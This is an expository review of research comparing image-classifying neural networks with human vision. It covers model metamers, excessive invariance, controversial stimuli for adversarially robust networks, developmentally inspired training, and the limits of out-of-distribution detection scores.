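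Robust accuracy measures whether a network keeps its answer when the input changes in a way that doesn't change people's answers. Researchers can use metamers to test the converse, whether people keep their answer when the input changes in a way that doesn't change the network's. Metamers are physically different inputs that a given system represents as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light.

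Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks instead of people.

1. Choose a photograph and one stage of the network, and record that stage's values, $A$.
2. Start from an image of faint random noise on a grey background, and record the values it produces at the same stage, $A'$.
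3. Compute the mismatch, $\|A-A'\|/\|A\|$.
4. Adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat for 24,000 steps.
5. Keep the result only if its values match the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired images match each other, and the network assigns both images to the same category.

Each stage computes its values only from the stage before it, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, including the final label, although they may differ at earlier ones. Later stages can discard information but cannot recover it. Metamers for early stages tend to look like the original photograph, while those for late stages can look very different.

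If a network discards only what people also disregard when naming an object, people should be able to name the objects in the network's metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Each participant saw either the original or a metamer of each photograph for 0.3 seconds, then a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each of the 12 experiments. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised about 89% of unaltered photographs, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

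People can use any difference to tell a metamer from the original, including differences that don't matter for naming the object. A network could therefore fail a test of whether people can tell the two apart even if it categorised exactly as people do, so the team didn't use that test.

For all ten ordinary networks, people recognised the metamers less well at each successive stage, and their performance was close to chance at the last stages. The networks still recognised these images as well as they recognised the photographs. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise, and participants' answers to them showed no reliable pattern. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results. So did two networks trained on repainted images to reduce their reliance on texture, so texture bias doesn't explain the results. Networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem, and their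 late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues found that people recognised the metamers of five adversarially trained image networks more often than those of the ordinary versions. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. But people still recognised metamers from the late stages of the adversarially trained networks less often than photographs. The test is also lenient, because someone choosing from 16 categories can beat chance even with a badly distorted image.

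The amount of robustness that a network gains seems to matter less than whether it had adversarial training at all. Across 26 image networks, robustness and the recognisability of last-stage metamers had a rank correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. (With so few networks, a modest link could easily go undetected.)

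A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, supports the same conclusion. One version filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other has a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people found the first version's metamers much easier to recognise.

### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The metamers that other networks failed to recognise were largely the ones people failed to recognise. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to differences that affect both people and other networks trained for the same task. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise, which suggests that the training removes some of these peculiarities.

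If that's right, an image that several networks represent in the same way as a photograph should be easier to recognise than one that only a single network does. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made such images, called metamers, over 40,000 optimisation steps, switching to the next network in a set every ten steps. With a set of four ordinary convolutional networks, even metamers matched at late stages of the networks were recognisable. Sets of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability. These judgements came from classifiers and image-quality formulas, so the study supports the explanation but doesn't show that people would agree.

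People might also have such peculiarities, with each person disregarding some differences that everyone else notices. Nobody can check, because nobody can make metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and changes in design greatly reduced the peculiarities of their networks, so a system that recognises objects needn't have them to the same degree. But this doesn't show that people avoid them.

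The search for metamers always starts from noise, so it may also find some kinds more easily than others. This could distort comparisons between networks, but it doesn't undermine the main result. Even one unrecognisable image that a network represents like a photograph of a dog shows that the network disregards something people need to recognise a dog, and the team found many such images.

### When keeping the same answer is the mistake

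An ordinary adversarial example exploits a network's excessive sensitivity by changing its answer while the content stays the same for people. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the content has changed for people. Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this failure in 2019, calling it excessive invariance, and argued that the standard training objective allows it.

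Suppose every cat in the training set has both whiskers and pointed ears, and no other animal has either. A network that checks only for whiskers makes no more training errors than one that checks for both, so training does not push it to use the ears. Someone can then replace the ears with anything, and the network will still classify the image as a cat.

Robustness to small changes doesn't rule this out. For a photograph $x$, let $H(x)$ be the images that people can't tell from it and $M(x)$ the images that a network represents in the same way. Let $C_{\text{people}}(x)$ and $C_{\text{net}}(x)$ be the images that people and the network put in the same category as $x$. Feather and colleagues' distinction then comes down to two separate conditions:

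$$\text{robustness: } H(x)\subseteq C_{\text{net}}(x),\qquad \text{recognisable metamers: } M(x)\subseteq C_{\text{people}}(x)$$

A network that calls everything a cat meets the robustness condition for every photograph, because its category includes every image. But it represents a dog and a cat identically at its last stage, so it fails the metamer condition badly. A network that copies its input meets the metamer condition, because it disregards nothing, but it can't recognise anything. A model of human vision has to meet both conditions and also be accurate.

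If the perturbation budget is too large, robustness itself can make a network misclassify images. Suppose a photograph shows a distant bird with a brightness of 0.50 against an even grey sky with a brightness of 0.55, a difference that people can see. The standard CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker can therefore raise every bird pixel by 0.025 and lower every sky pixel by 0.025, which produces a blank image with a brightness of 0.525 everywhere. A classifier that is robust at this photograph must still classify the blank image as a bird.

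The same change turns a photograph of a distant aeroplane with the same two brightness levels into the same blank image, which a classifier that is robust at the aeroplane photograph must label an aeroplane. No classifier can give that image both labels, so none can be robust at both photographs. The same argument applies to any two images with different labels that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in every value, because the image halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both in every value.

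Adversarial training copies the label from the original photograph, so it would train the network to answer "bird" for the blank image and, in effect, to ignore whether the bird is there. In 2020, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described this trade-off, in which defending a network against changes that people ignore can make it disregard changes that people care about. They altered images within limits for which some networks were provably robust, and human labellers put the altered images in a different class. The networks kept their original answers, so they were wrong about these images.

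Standard robust accuracy can't detect excessive invariance, because it counts a network as correct whenever the network keeps the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer showed their labelled class, but their raters saw only images that the network got wrong. If an attack had removed an object and the network had kept its answer, the image would have counted as a success and not been checked. Their study therefore doesn't estimate how common excessive invariance is at the standard budget.

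### Images built to make robust networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models confidently give it different labels. At least one of the models must disagree with people about such an image, so people's answers show which. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tested networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 this way in 2020. Reznik and colleagues report that when one network was adversarially trained and the other wasn't, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, the images were often unrecognisable.

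An unrecognisable image is a poor test of where a network draws the line between two categories, because a classifier trained to tell lions from ships has to choose a label for every input, even one that shows neither. Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for disagreements among images that contain object-like forms.

They used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). On a sample of 1,000 images, the networks had robust accuracies of 42.2%, 60.1%, 49.7% and 62.3%. The images came from BigGAN, a generator trained to produce pictures of ImageNet classes. For networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and categories $A$ and $B$, a search adjusted the generator's input to minimise

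$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the generated image. This expression is small only if both probabilities are high. It is about 0.2 if each network gives its assigned category a probability of 0.9, but about 2.3 if one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1. The search controlled 128 numbers that determine the picture's details and two more that set the mixture of the two classes. In each round it tried 22 candidates and shifted its next guesses towards the best ones, for up to 500 rounds. It used only the networks' output probabilities, so it didn't depend on gradients, which some defences distort.

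The eight categories were indigo bird, lion, tailed frog, golden retriever, container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane. Each of the six pairs of networks had 56 possible assignments of two different categories, with three images for each assignment, making 1,008 images in total. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so ten people saw each image. For each image, they chose between the two networks' categories, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

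| Whose answers | Images | Agreement with a participant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those built to split it from another network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those built with two of the other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
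| Another participant, average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

People mostly agreed with one another, so the images weren't meaningless to them. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time. The average was bound to be 50%, so this result is less damaging than it sounds.

### Why the four networks had to average 50%

On every image, the two networks that produced it give opposite answers and the participant chooses one of them. The choice therefore matches exactly one network. If $a_{ij}$ is the rate at which people agree with network $i$ on the images that split it from network $j$, then

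$$a_{ij}+a_{ji}=1$$

Each of the four networks appears in three pairs, and every pair has the same number of images. A network's overall rate $a_i$ is the average of its three rates. Adding up all four gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}a_i=\frac13\sum_{\text{6 pairs}}(a_{ij}+a_{ji})=\frac63=2$$

so the average is one half, whatever people answer. The reported rates are 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, which add up to exactly 200%.

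The same constraint keeps the four networks' average agreement with people near 50% on any subset of images. Reznik and colleagues found that agreement also stayed near 50% on images that all ten participants put in the same category, and on trials where participants said they were certain. Because of the constraint, these results don't show that the mismatch is any worse.

The experiment could still have singled out one network. If people's answers had always matched ConvNeXt-L's, it would have scored 100% and the other three would have averaged a third. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who answered according to one network's probabilities, with realistic variability, and that network matched their answers 85% to 88% of the time, even on images built to split it from the others. Real participants' answers split no more unevenly than 58% to 42% between the networks in any pair,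 and no split differed significantly from an even one. So none of the four has categories close enough to people's to match their answers clearly better than the others on these images. This result doesn't show how far the networks are from people on images in general, because a search for disagreements would find them even between two networks that agree with people about almost everything.

Another score uses confidence as well as choice, so the constraint doesn't fix its average. Two networks with opposite answers can differ in how strongly they prefer them, and the score rises if a network's strong preferences coincide with people's confident choices. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores were lower and not significant. All four scored well below what participants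 get when they predict each other's answers. This suggests a weak correspondence between the convolutional networks and people.

### Networks that played no part in choosing the images

The 17 further networks are better evidence because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to build or select the images, and nothing forced their agreement with people towards a particular value. The team took them from the top of RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, leaving out smaller versions of the networks used in the search and any that shared weights with those networks.

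Each of the 17 networks agreed with people more often than chance, at rates from 60.7% to 73.2%, but less often than people agreed with one another. On average, a network agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than a second participant did, a gap well outside the margin of error. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time.

To see what 67.3% means, compare the networks with the majority answer to each image. Participants gave the majority answer on 88.1% of trials. Suppose that a network gives it on a share $q$ of images, and that its mistakes are equally common on clear and unclear images. Then

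$$0.881\,q+0.119\,(1-q)=0.673$$

which gives $q\approx 0.73$. A robust network would thus side with the majority on roughly three images in four. Always guessing at random would give one in two.

The search looked for images on which robust networks disagree, so these images are harder for networks than a random selection. Some of the 17 networks have the same basic design as those in the search, including two other versions of Swin-L. Adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks, so part of the 14-point gap may be a transferred attack. People have no such disadvantage because the search never used their answers. The gap is good evidence that robust networks and people draw some category boundaries differently, but it overstates how often they would disagree about ordinary photographs.

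The experiment also provides little evidence on whether more robust networks have more human-like categories. Across the 17 networks, agreement with people had no significant rank correlation with clean accuracy, network size or accuracy under a 100-step attack. The estimates ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Feather and colleagues' comparison of 25 adversarially trained networks is also too small to rule one out, but neither study found evidence that further gains in robust accuracy bring large gains in agreement.

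### Why robustness near photographs isn't enough

According to Reznik and colleagues, the disagreement arises because adversarial training fixes a network's answers within a small distance of each training photograph but does not directly constrain them elsewhere. A picture that mixes features of a lion and a container ship is not that close to any training photograph. People can often still say which it looks more like, but two robust networks can confidently give opposite answers.

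This also explains how robust networks can share some of people's sensitivities, as the experiments with gradients and perturbations suggest, and still draw different boundaries. Altering a photograph of a dog to make the network call it a frog may produce images that look like frogs to people, because the network has learned visible features of frogs. But learning those features doesn't determine which mixtures of the two animals, or which images of static, the network will call a frog. By Salvatore and colleagues' measure, the images that even the most robust networks accept as one class are much more varied than photographs of one class.

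A possible remedy is to train a network to model what images of each class look like, not only how to tell the classes apart. A network that learned the range of images that count as lions would have some basis for classifying a strange picture unlike any training photograph. In the 2020 experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, classifiers that worked at least partly in this way predicted people's answers to controversial stimuli better than purely discriminative ones did. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators had a human-like shape bias and made errors similar to people's. Such classifiers have not yet been compared with people on controversial ImageNet images.

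## Does training on human-like visual experience reduce the vulnerability?

Adversarial training makes networks more robust by showing them attacked photographs, but people learn from ordinary sights and don't need such training. Their early visual experience also differs from a network's. A newborn's vision is blurred, nearly colourless and insensitive to faint contrast, and it takes years to reach adult levels, whereas a network usually gets sharp, full-colour images from its first training step. If this difference helps to make networks vulnerable, a network trained on images that mimic the development of human vision should be harder to attack.

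Some researchers have tested this by changing the images a network learns from, and others by putting a fixed model of the eye in front of the network. A third group kept the images the same and changed which answers training rewards, so that the network agrees with people about which objects are similar.

### Growing up in 300 epochs

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes a training schedule, the developmental visual diet, based on measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. Each epoch, or pass through the training images, corresponds to an age of $t$ months. A program degrades every training image to match human eyesight at that age but keeps its label. The test images are always sharp.

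Three things change with age. For acuity, the program blurs an image $w$ pixels wide with a bell-shaped filter of width

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where $x$ is the person's score on an eye chart, from 20/600 in a newborn to 20/20 in an adult. In an image 224 pixels wide, the blur shrinks from about 9 pixels to 0.3.

For contrast sensitivity, the program splits the image into wave patterns and deletes every pattern whose power is below

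$$T_t=\frac{\beta\,P_{\max}\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. If $C_t$ is close to 0 at birth and $\beta$ is $10^{-4}$, a pattern is kept only if its amplitude is at least a hundredth of the strongest pattern's. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero.

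For colour, the program mixes the image with a grey copy of itself:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}}+S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

where $S_t$ rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The setting $\alpha$ fixes how many months pass in each epoch. Training lasts 300 epochs, so at one month per epoch the 25 years span the whole of training. At four months per epoch, the network reaches adult vision after 75 epochs and trains on nearly unaltered images for the rest.

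### Shape bias and its controls

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They report three versions of the visual diet, which also differ in their contrast settings.

| Training | Months per epoch | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0.34 | 62.99% |
| DVD-P, tuned for accuracy | 4 | 0.70 | 65.03% |
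| DVD-B, a compromise | 2 | 0.83 | about 58.7% |
| DVD-S, tuned for shape bias | 1 | 0.90 | given only in a graph |

Adults score about 0.96 on the cue-conflict images that measure shape bias. The team chose the three versions from 48 combinations of settings by their accuracy and their shape bias on these images, which favours a high score. But they made that choice on a smaller dataset, and shape bias still rose when they used the same settings on ecoset and ImageNet. The DVD-B settings also raised it in eight other network designs.

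Because the cue-conflict test has its own problems, the team added another test, in which objects such as a cat or a teapot appear only through the arrangement of parts of a scene, like clouds or market stalls. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.71% of images, and DVD-S did so in 36.21%. A network trained on repainted images, which has a high shape bias by the usual measure, scored 14.32%. The diet therefore seems to help the network use overall shape, though DVD-S still misses most of the hidden objects.

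To test whether the order of the stages matters or any mixture of degraded images would work, the team shuffled the ages, so that a network might see a ten-year-old's view before a newborn's. The network trained in age order had a higher shape bias from about 20 months onwards, averaged over three training runs. This control measured only shape bias, so it doesn't show that order matters for attacks.

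The team also trained networks with one or two of the changes at a time. Contrast alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three changes in this experiment. Blur alone gave only 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44. These are single training runs, but the gap is large. Blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse patterns, however faint, while the contrast threshold removes faint patterns of any width, leaving mostly the strong outlines of large objects.

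That result fits the account of non-robust features, many of which are faint. The threshold hides many of them from the network early in training, but they return as the network's vision matures, and training then reinforces their use.

### How strong were the attacks?

Lu and colleagues also attacked DVD-B. At the largest perturbation they allowed, the ordinary network kept 17% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, while DVD-B kept 40%. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one, they kept 11% and 39%, respectively. In single training runs, robustness rose from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S.

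The largest budget for these two attacks was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. It is also about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so saving the attacked picture would usually round the whole perturbation away.

A rough calculation shows what the gain could mean at larger budgets. Suppose accuracy falls exponentially with the budget:

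$$\text{accuracy}(\epsilon)\approx A\,e^{-\epsilon/s}$$

where $A$ is the clean accuracy and $s$ measures how far a typical image is from an error. With the clean accuracies in the table and the PGD results, $s$ is about 0.0006 for the ordinary network and 0.0024 for DVD-B, so the diet roughly quadruples the distance. DVD-B would then keep about 12% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.1% at 4/255, where the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks keep about 60%. The rule is only a guess about the shape of the curve. It does give the ordinary network 0.07% at 1/255, close to the 0.15% that Redgrave and Czajka measured for theirs on photographs of birds.

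Even at 0.001, the results depend on the attack working properly. Gradient attacks can fail because a network has few errors nearby, or because its gradients don't point towards the errors it has, which is called gradient masking. Lu and colleagues did not test for masking or run AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes signs of gradient masking. In networks without masking, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method correlates with accuracy under AutoAttack, while networks with masking are much more accurate under the fast gradient sign method. Another sign is that accuracy stays above zero when PGD has no limit on the perturbation, since an attacker with no limit can turn any image into any other. Lu and colleagues' tests stop at a perturbation budget where DVD-B is still 39% accurate, so they can't show whether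 its accuracy would fall to zero.

DVD-B is tested as an ordinary ResNet-50 with no filter in front of it, so it lacks the most common causes of gradient masking. Its gain is therefore probably real, though small. Masking can't be ruled out, because it can also appear in networks with no obvious cause for it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with fixed weights and a trained, fully differentiable front end. The combined model was unusually resistant to gradient attacks and still accurate on clean images, and the researchers traced the resistance to masking.

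The other "black-box attacks" in Lu and colleagues' tests are random noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors. The diet helped a great deal there. Under the strongest impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the network trained on it was about three times as accurate as the ordinary network. But this is robustness to image damage, and Yin and colleagues' work on fog and noise showed that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another.

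The comparison with adversarial training shows the same split. Lu and colleagues trained networks against PGD with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255, and these did better than DVD-B on the white-box attacks. DVD-B was about twice as accurate under strong impulse noise, did as well or better on most other kinds of image damage, and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. Lu and colleagues call the diet a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which is fair for everyday image damage and computing time but not for the attacks that adversarial training is meant to stop.

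### Blur without the rest

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, used blur alone. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on heavily blurred images for 13 epochs, mildly blurred ones for 27 and mostly sharp ones for the remaining 160. To stop the network from forgetting what it had learned, they kept some blurred images in the later stages, about 20% in the last one. The table gives the error rates on clean and damaged images, and how often PGD attacks succeeded with a budget of 2/255.

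| Training | Clean error | Error on damaged images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.43% | 24.60% | 54.31% |
| Blur first | 6.63% | 17.58% | 50.37% |
| Smoothing inside the network, reduced over time | 5.79% | 27.87% | 46.23% |
| Adversarial training ($L_2$) | 6.24% | 16.29% | 21.01% |
| Adversarial training and blur first | 9.01% | 15.82% | 21.36% |

Blur-first training cut errors on damaged images by more than a quarter but lowered the attack's success rate by only four points. Adding it to adversarial training didn't reduce attack success, and it raised the error on clean images by almost three points. The attack also looks weak. An ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues tested kept only 4.49% accuracy against $L_2$ perturbations of length 0.25, while this attack's limit of 2/255 per value allows a length of up to 0.43. The two limits aren't equivalent, but the attack's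 54% success rate against an undefended network suggests that a better attack would find many more errors.

Most of the gain on damaged images seems to come from including blurred images in training. When Raj and Gandhi blurred a random 20% of the images throughout training, the error on damaged images was 18.02%, only slightly higher than with the developmental order, and the error on clean images was lower. Reversing the order gave 35.98%, but that network spent its last 160 epochs on heavily blurred images, so it was bound to do badly on sharp ones.

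*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* uses a similar schedule to train networks on unlabelled videos of objects, with images that go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. Its abstract lists tests on damaged images, silhouettes and depth judgements, but no adversarial attacks.

### A model of the eye in front of the network

A person's eyes filter every image, in adulthood as well as infancy. Yue, Zhang and colleagues, in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, placed a simulated retina in front of three standard networks and kept it there during both training and testing. Gap junctions are electrical connections between neighbouring cells, and in the simulation each pixel drives one cell, whose voltage $V_i$ follows

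$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

$I_i$ is the input from the pixel, and $c$, $g_L$ and $E_L$ describe how the cell stores and leaks charge. The sum over the neighbouring cells pulls each cell's voltage towards theirs, which smooths out small isolated changes. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the network receives each cell's largest voltage in place of the pixel.

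Under PGD, the three networks with the filter were 43.61% to 68.41% accurate, while networks defended by image compression fell to about 10%. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised the filtered networks' accuracy to between 69.13% and 84.98%, compared with about 89% for undefended networks without any attack.

These figures probably overstate the networks' robustness. Two of the three noise-trained networks were more accurate under PGD than under the single-step fast gradient sign method. The one built on ResNet-50 scored 83.09% under PGD and 75.71% under the single-step attack. With the same budget, many steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the attack was probably following misleading gradients. Yue and colleagues also report that the filter's advantage disappears if training gradients can pass through it, which they say would give attackers an opening.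 They compare blocking the gradient to the retina's lack of feedback from the visual cortex. Even if that comparison is sound biology, a white-box attacker knows what the filter does and can estimate its effect on each pixel. If the defence depends on attackers not doing this, it may offer much less protection than reported.

Other front ends imitate the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, or the eye's loss of detail away from the centre of gaze. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, asked whether human-like early processing makes the rest of a network more human-like. They relied on a 2019 finding by Hénaff and colleagues that people represent natural video along a straighter path than the pixels follow. If $x_t$ is the representation of frame $t$ and $v_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$ is the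 change between frames, the curvature at that moment is the angle between successive changes:

$$c_t=\arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

Changes that keep the same direction give an angle of 0°, and a right-angled turn gives 90°.

Video traced a more curved path at the output of ordinary image classifiers than it did in pixels, while most adversarially trained classifiers made the path straighter. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened video more were also more accurate under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Biologically inspired components straightened video in the early stages of a network, but not reliably in the later stages that determine the category. Networks chosen for their robustness to everyday image damage didn't straighten video as the adversarially trained ones did. Straightness is only one property of human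 vision, but these results suggest that a human-like first stage doesn't ensure that later stages discard the same information people do. Feather and colleagues' metamers for the AlexNet with a cortex-like first stage also supported this conclusion.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

Changing the training targets is a more direct way to teach a network which things people group together. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) started from existing human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one that doesn't belong.

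1. Take a large image network and fit a simple transformation of its internal values, so that it predicts people's choices and how uncertain they were. This network is the teacher. On new triplets it matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, against a ceiling of 66.67% set by how often people agree with one another.
2. Sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher, and form new triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
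3. Let the teacher judge these triplets, which gives far more judgements than people could supply.
4. Fine-tune other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The 2024 preprint of the same work gives the loss. For each triplet, the teacher's three pairwise similarities become probabilities $p_1,p_2,p_3$ and the student's become $q_1,q_2,q_3$, in proportion to the exponential of each similarity (divided by a constant). The student then minimises

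$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a student gives a lizard and a leaf a similarity of 3, the lizard and a dog 2, and the dog and the leaf 1, which convert to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the teacher gives the lizard and the dog 3 and the other pairs 1, its probabilities are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the loss is about 0.74. Training lowers the loss by moving the lizard closer to the dog. One of the networks placed lizards near plants, probably because of their colour, texture and background, but placed them near other animals after fine-tuning.

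The team then collected new judgements from 473 people. On triplets of very different things, the original networks chose the same odd one out as most people did in 36.09% to 57.38% of cases, and the fine-tuned networks did so in 65.70% to 68.56%. Guessing would give 33%. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 61.92% of the time, so the fine-tuned networks predicted the majority better than a typical person did. Networks trained on ecoset, whose categories are meant to reflect everyday human experience, matched people's judgements poorly. Choosing more human-like photographs therefore improved agreement with people less than changing the targets did.

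The aligned networks also learned a new category from a single example better in 32 of 40 comparisons, and performed better when the training and test images came from different subgroups of a class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The ImageNet-A photographs are unaltered, although researchers sometimes call them natural adversarial examples, and the paper's main robustness results include no attack on pixels. There is also reason to expect little protection against such attacks. By the theorem of Wang, Gao and Qi, a model is safe if any two inputs that are close for people are also close for the model, including a photograph and its attacked copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues matched the distances between different, unaltered photographs. A student model can reproduce all of those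 distances and still place an attacked photograph of a lizard far from the original, because its training never compares the two.

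## Why do models fail to flag unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier has to label every picture, even one that shows none of its classes. Developers want to catch such inputs with a detector, which scores how unusual each input is relative to a reference distribution, usually the training distribution, and sets aside those that score too high. Most detectors take this score from the classifier itself. But training shapes a classifier's internal values only on the training distribution, so these values can be unreliable for other inputs.

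### What detectors compute

For an input $x$, the last internal layer of a classifier produces a list of features, $\phi(x)$. The output layer turns them into one raw number per class, the logit $z_c(x)$, and then into probabilities:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\exp z_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp z_k(x)}$$

Three common scores are higher for inputs that seem more familiar:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}=\max_c p_c(x),\qquad s_{\text{energy}}=\log\sum_c\exp z_c(x)$$

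$$s_{\text{Maha}}=-\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the network's confidence in its answer. The energy score also reflects the overall size of the logits, which the probabilities discard. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −5 and −5, but the energy scores are about 10 and 5. (Researchers usually write the energy with the opposite sign.)

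The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues used in 2018 to detect unfamiliar inputs, measures how far an input's features are from the average features of a class, relative to how much the training images of a class vary around their average. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images vary little. If a feature has a standard deviation of 2, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance, but if the standard deviation is 0.5, the same deviation adds 16.

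The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three familiar images get unusualness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones get 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector in use also needs a threshold, so researchers often report what fraction of unfamiliar images get through when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

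### Features that training never needed

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas can't fix these scores, because neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. The Mahalanobis score measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training images, and the MSP measures whether the network is unsure which label to give.

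One simple example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of images from those classes correctly. When it was shown dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training did not reward the network for separating cats from dogs, because features that both animals share were enough to tell a cat from a truck.

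Li and colleagues measured how much information the features of larger networks contain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector has no unfamiliar images to learn from. The team tested four ImageNet networks on three sets of unfamiliar images: photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and photographs of plants and animals. Even the oracle made many mistakes on the harder sets, and the team calls its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible one might do better.

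A second source of error is that the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every feature, including those that don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones by five standard deviations in just one of them. Using that feature alone would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1. But over all 512 features, the squared distance of a familiar image averages about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift in the one feature adds only 25 on average, so the AUROC drops to about 0.7.

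In real networks, keeping only the directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worked worse than all the directions together on textures and on plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't choose the right directions in advance.

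### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits depend on the features too, so they can't separate inputs with the same features. These scores also reflect uncertainty about the label, not only novelty. An ImageNet photograph of a desk and a lamp belongs to the training distribution, but a network may well split its probability between the two labels. Li and colleagues found that photographs with several valid labels had much higher uncertainty than other familiar ones. The AUROC for distinguishing these multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6.

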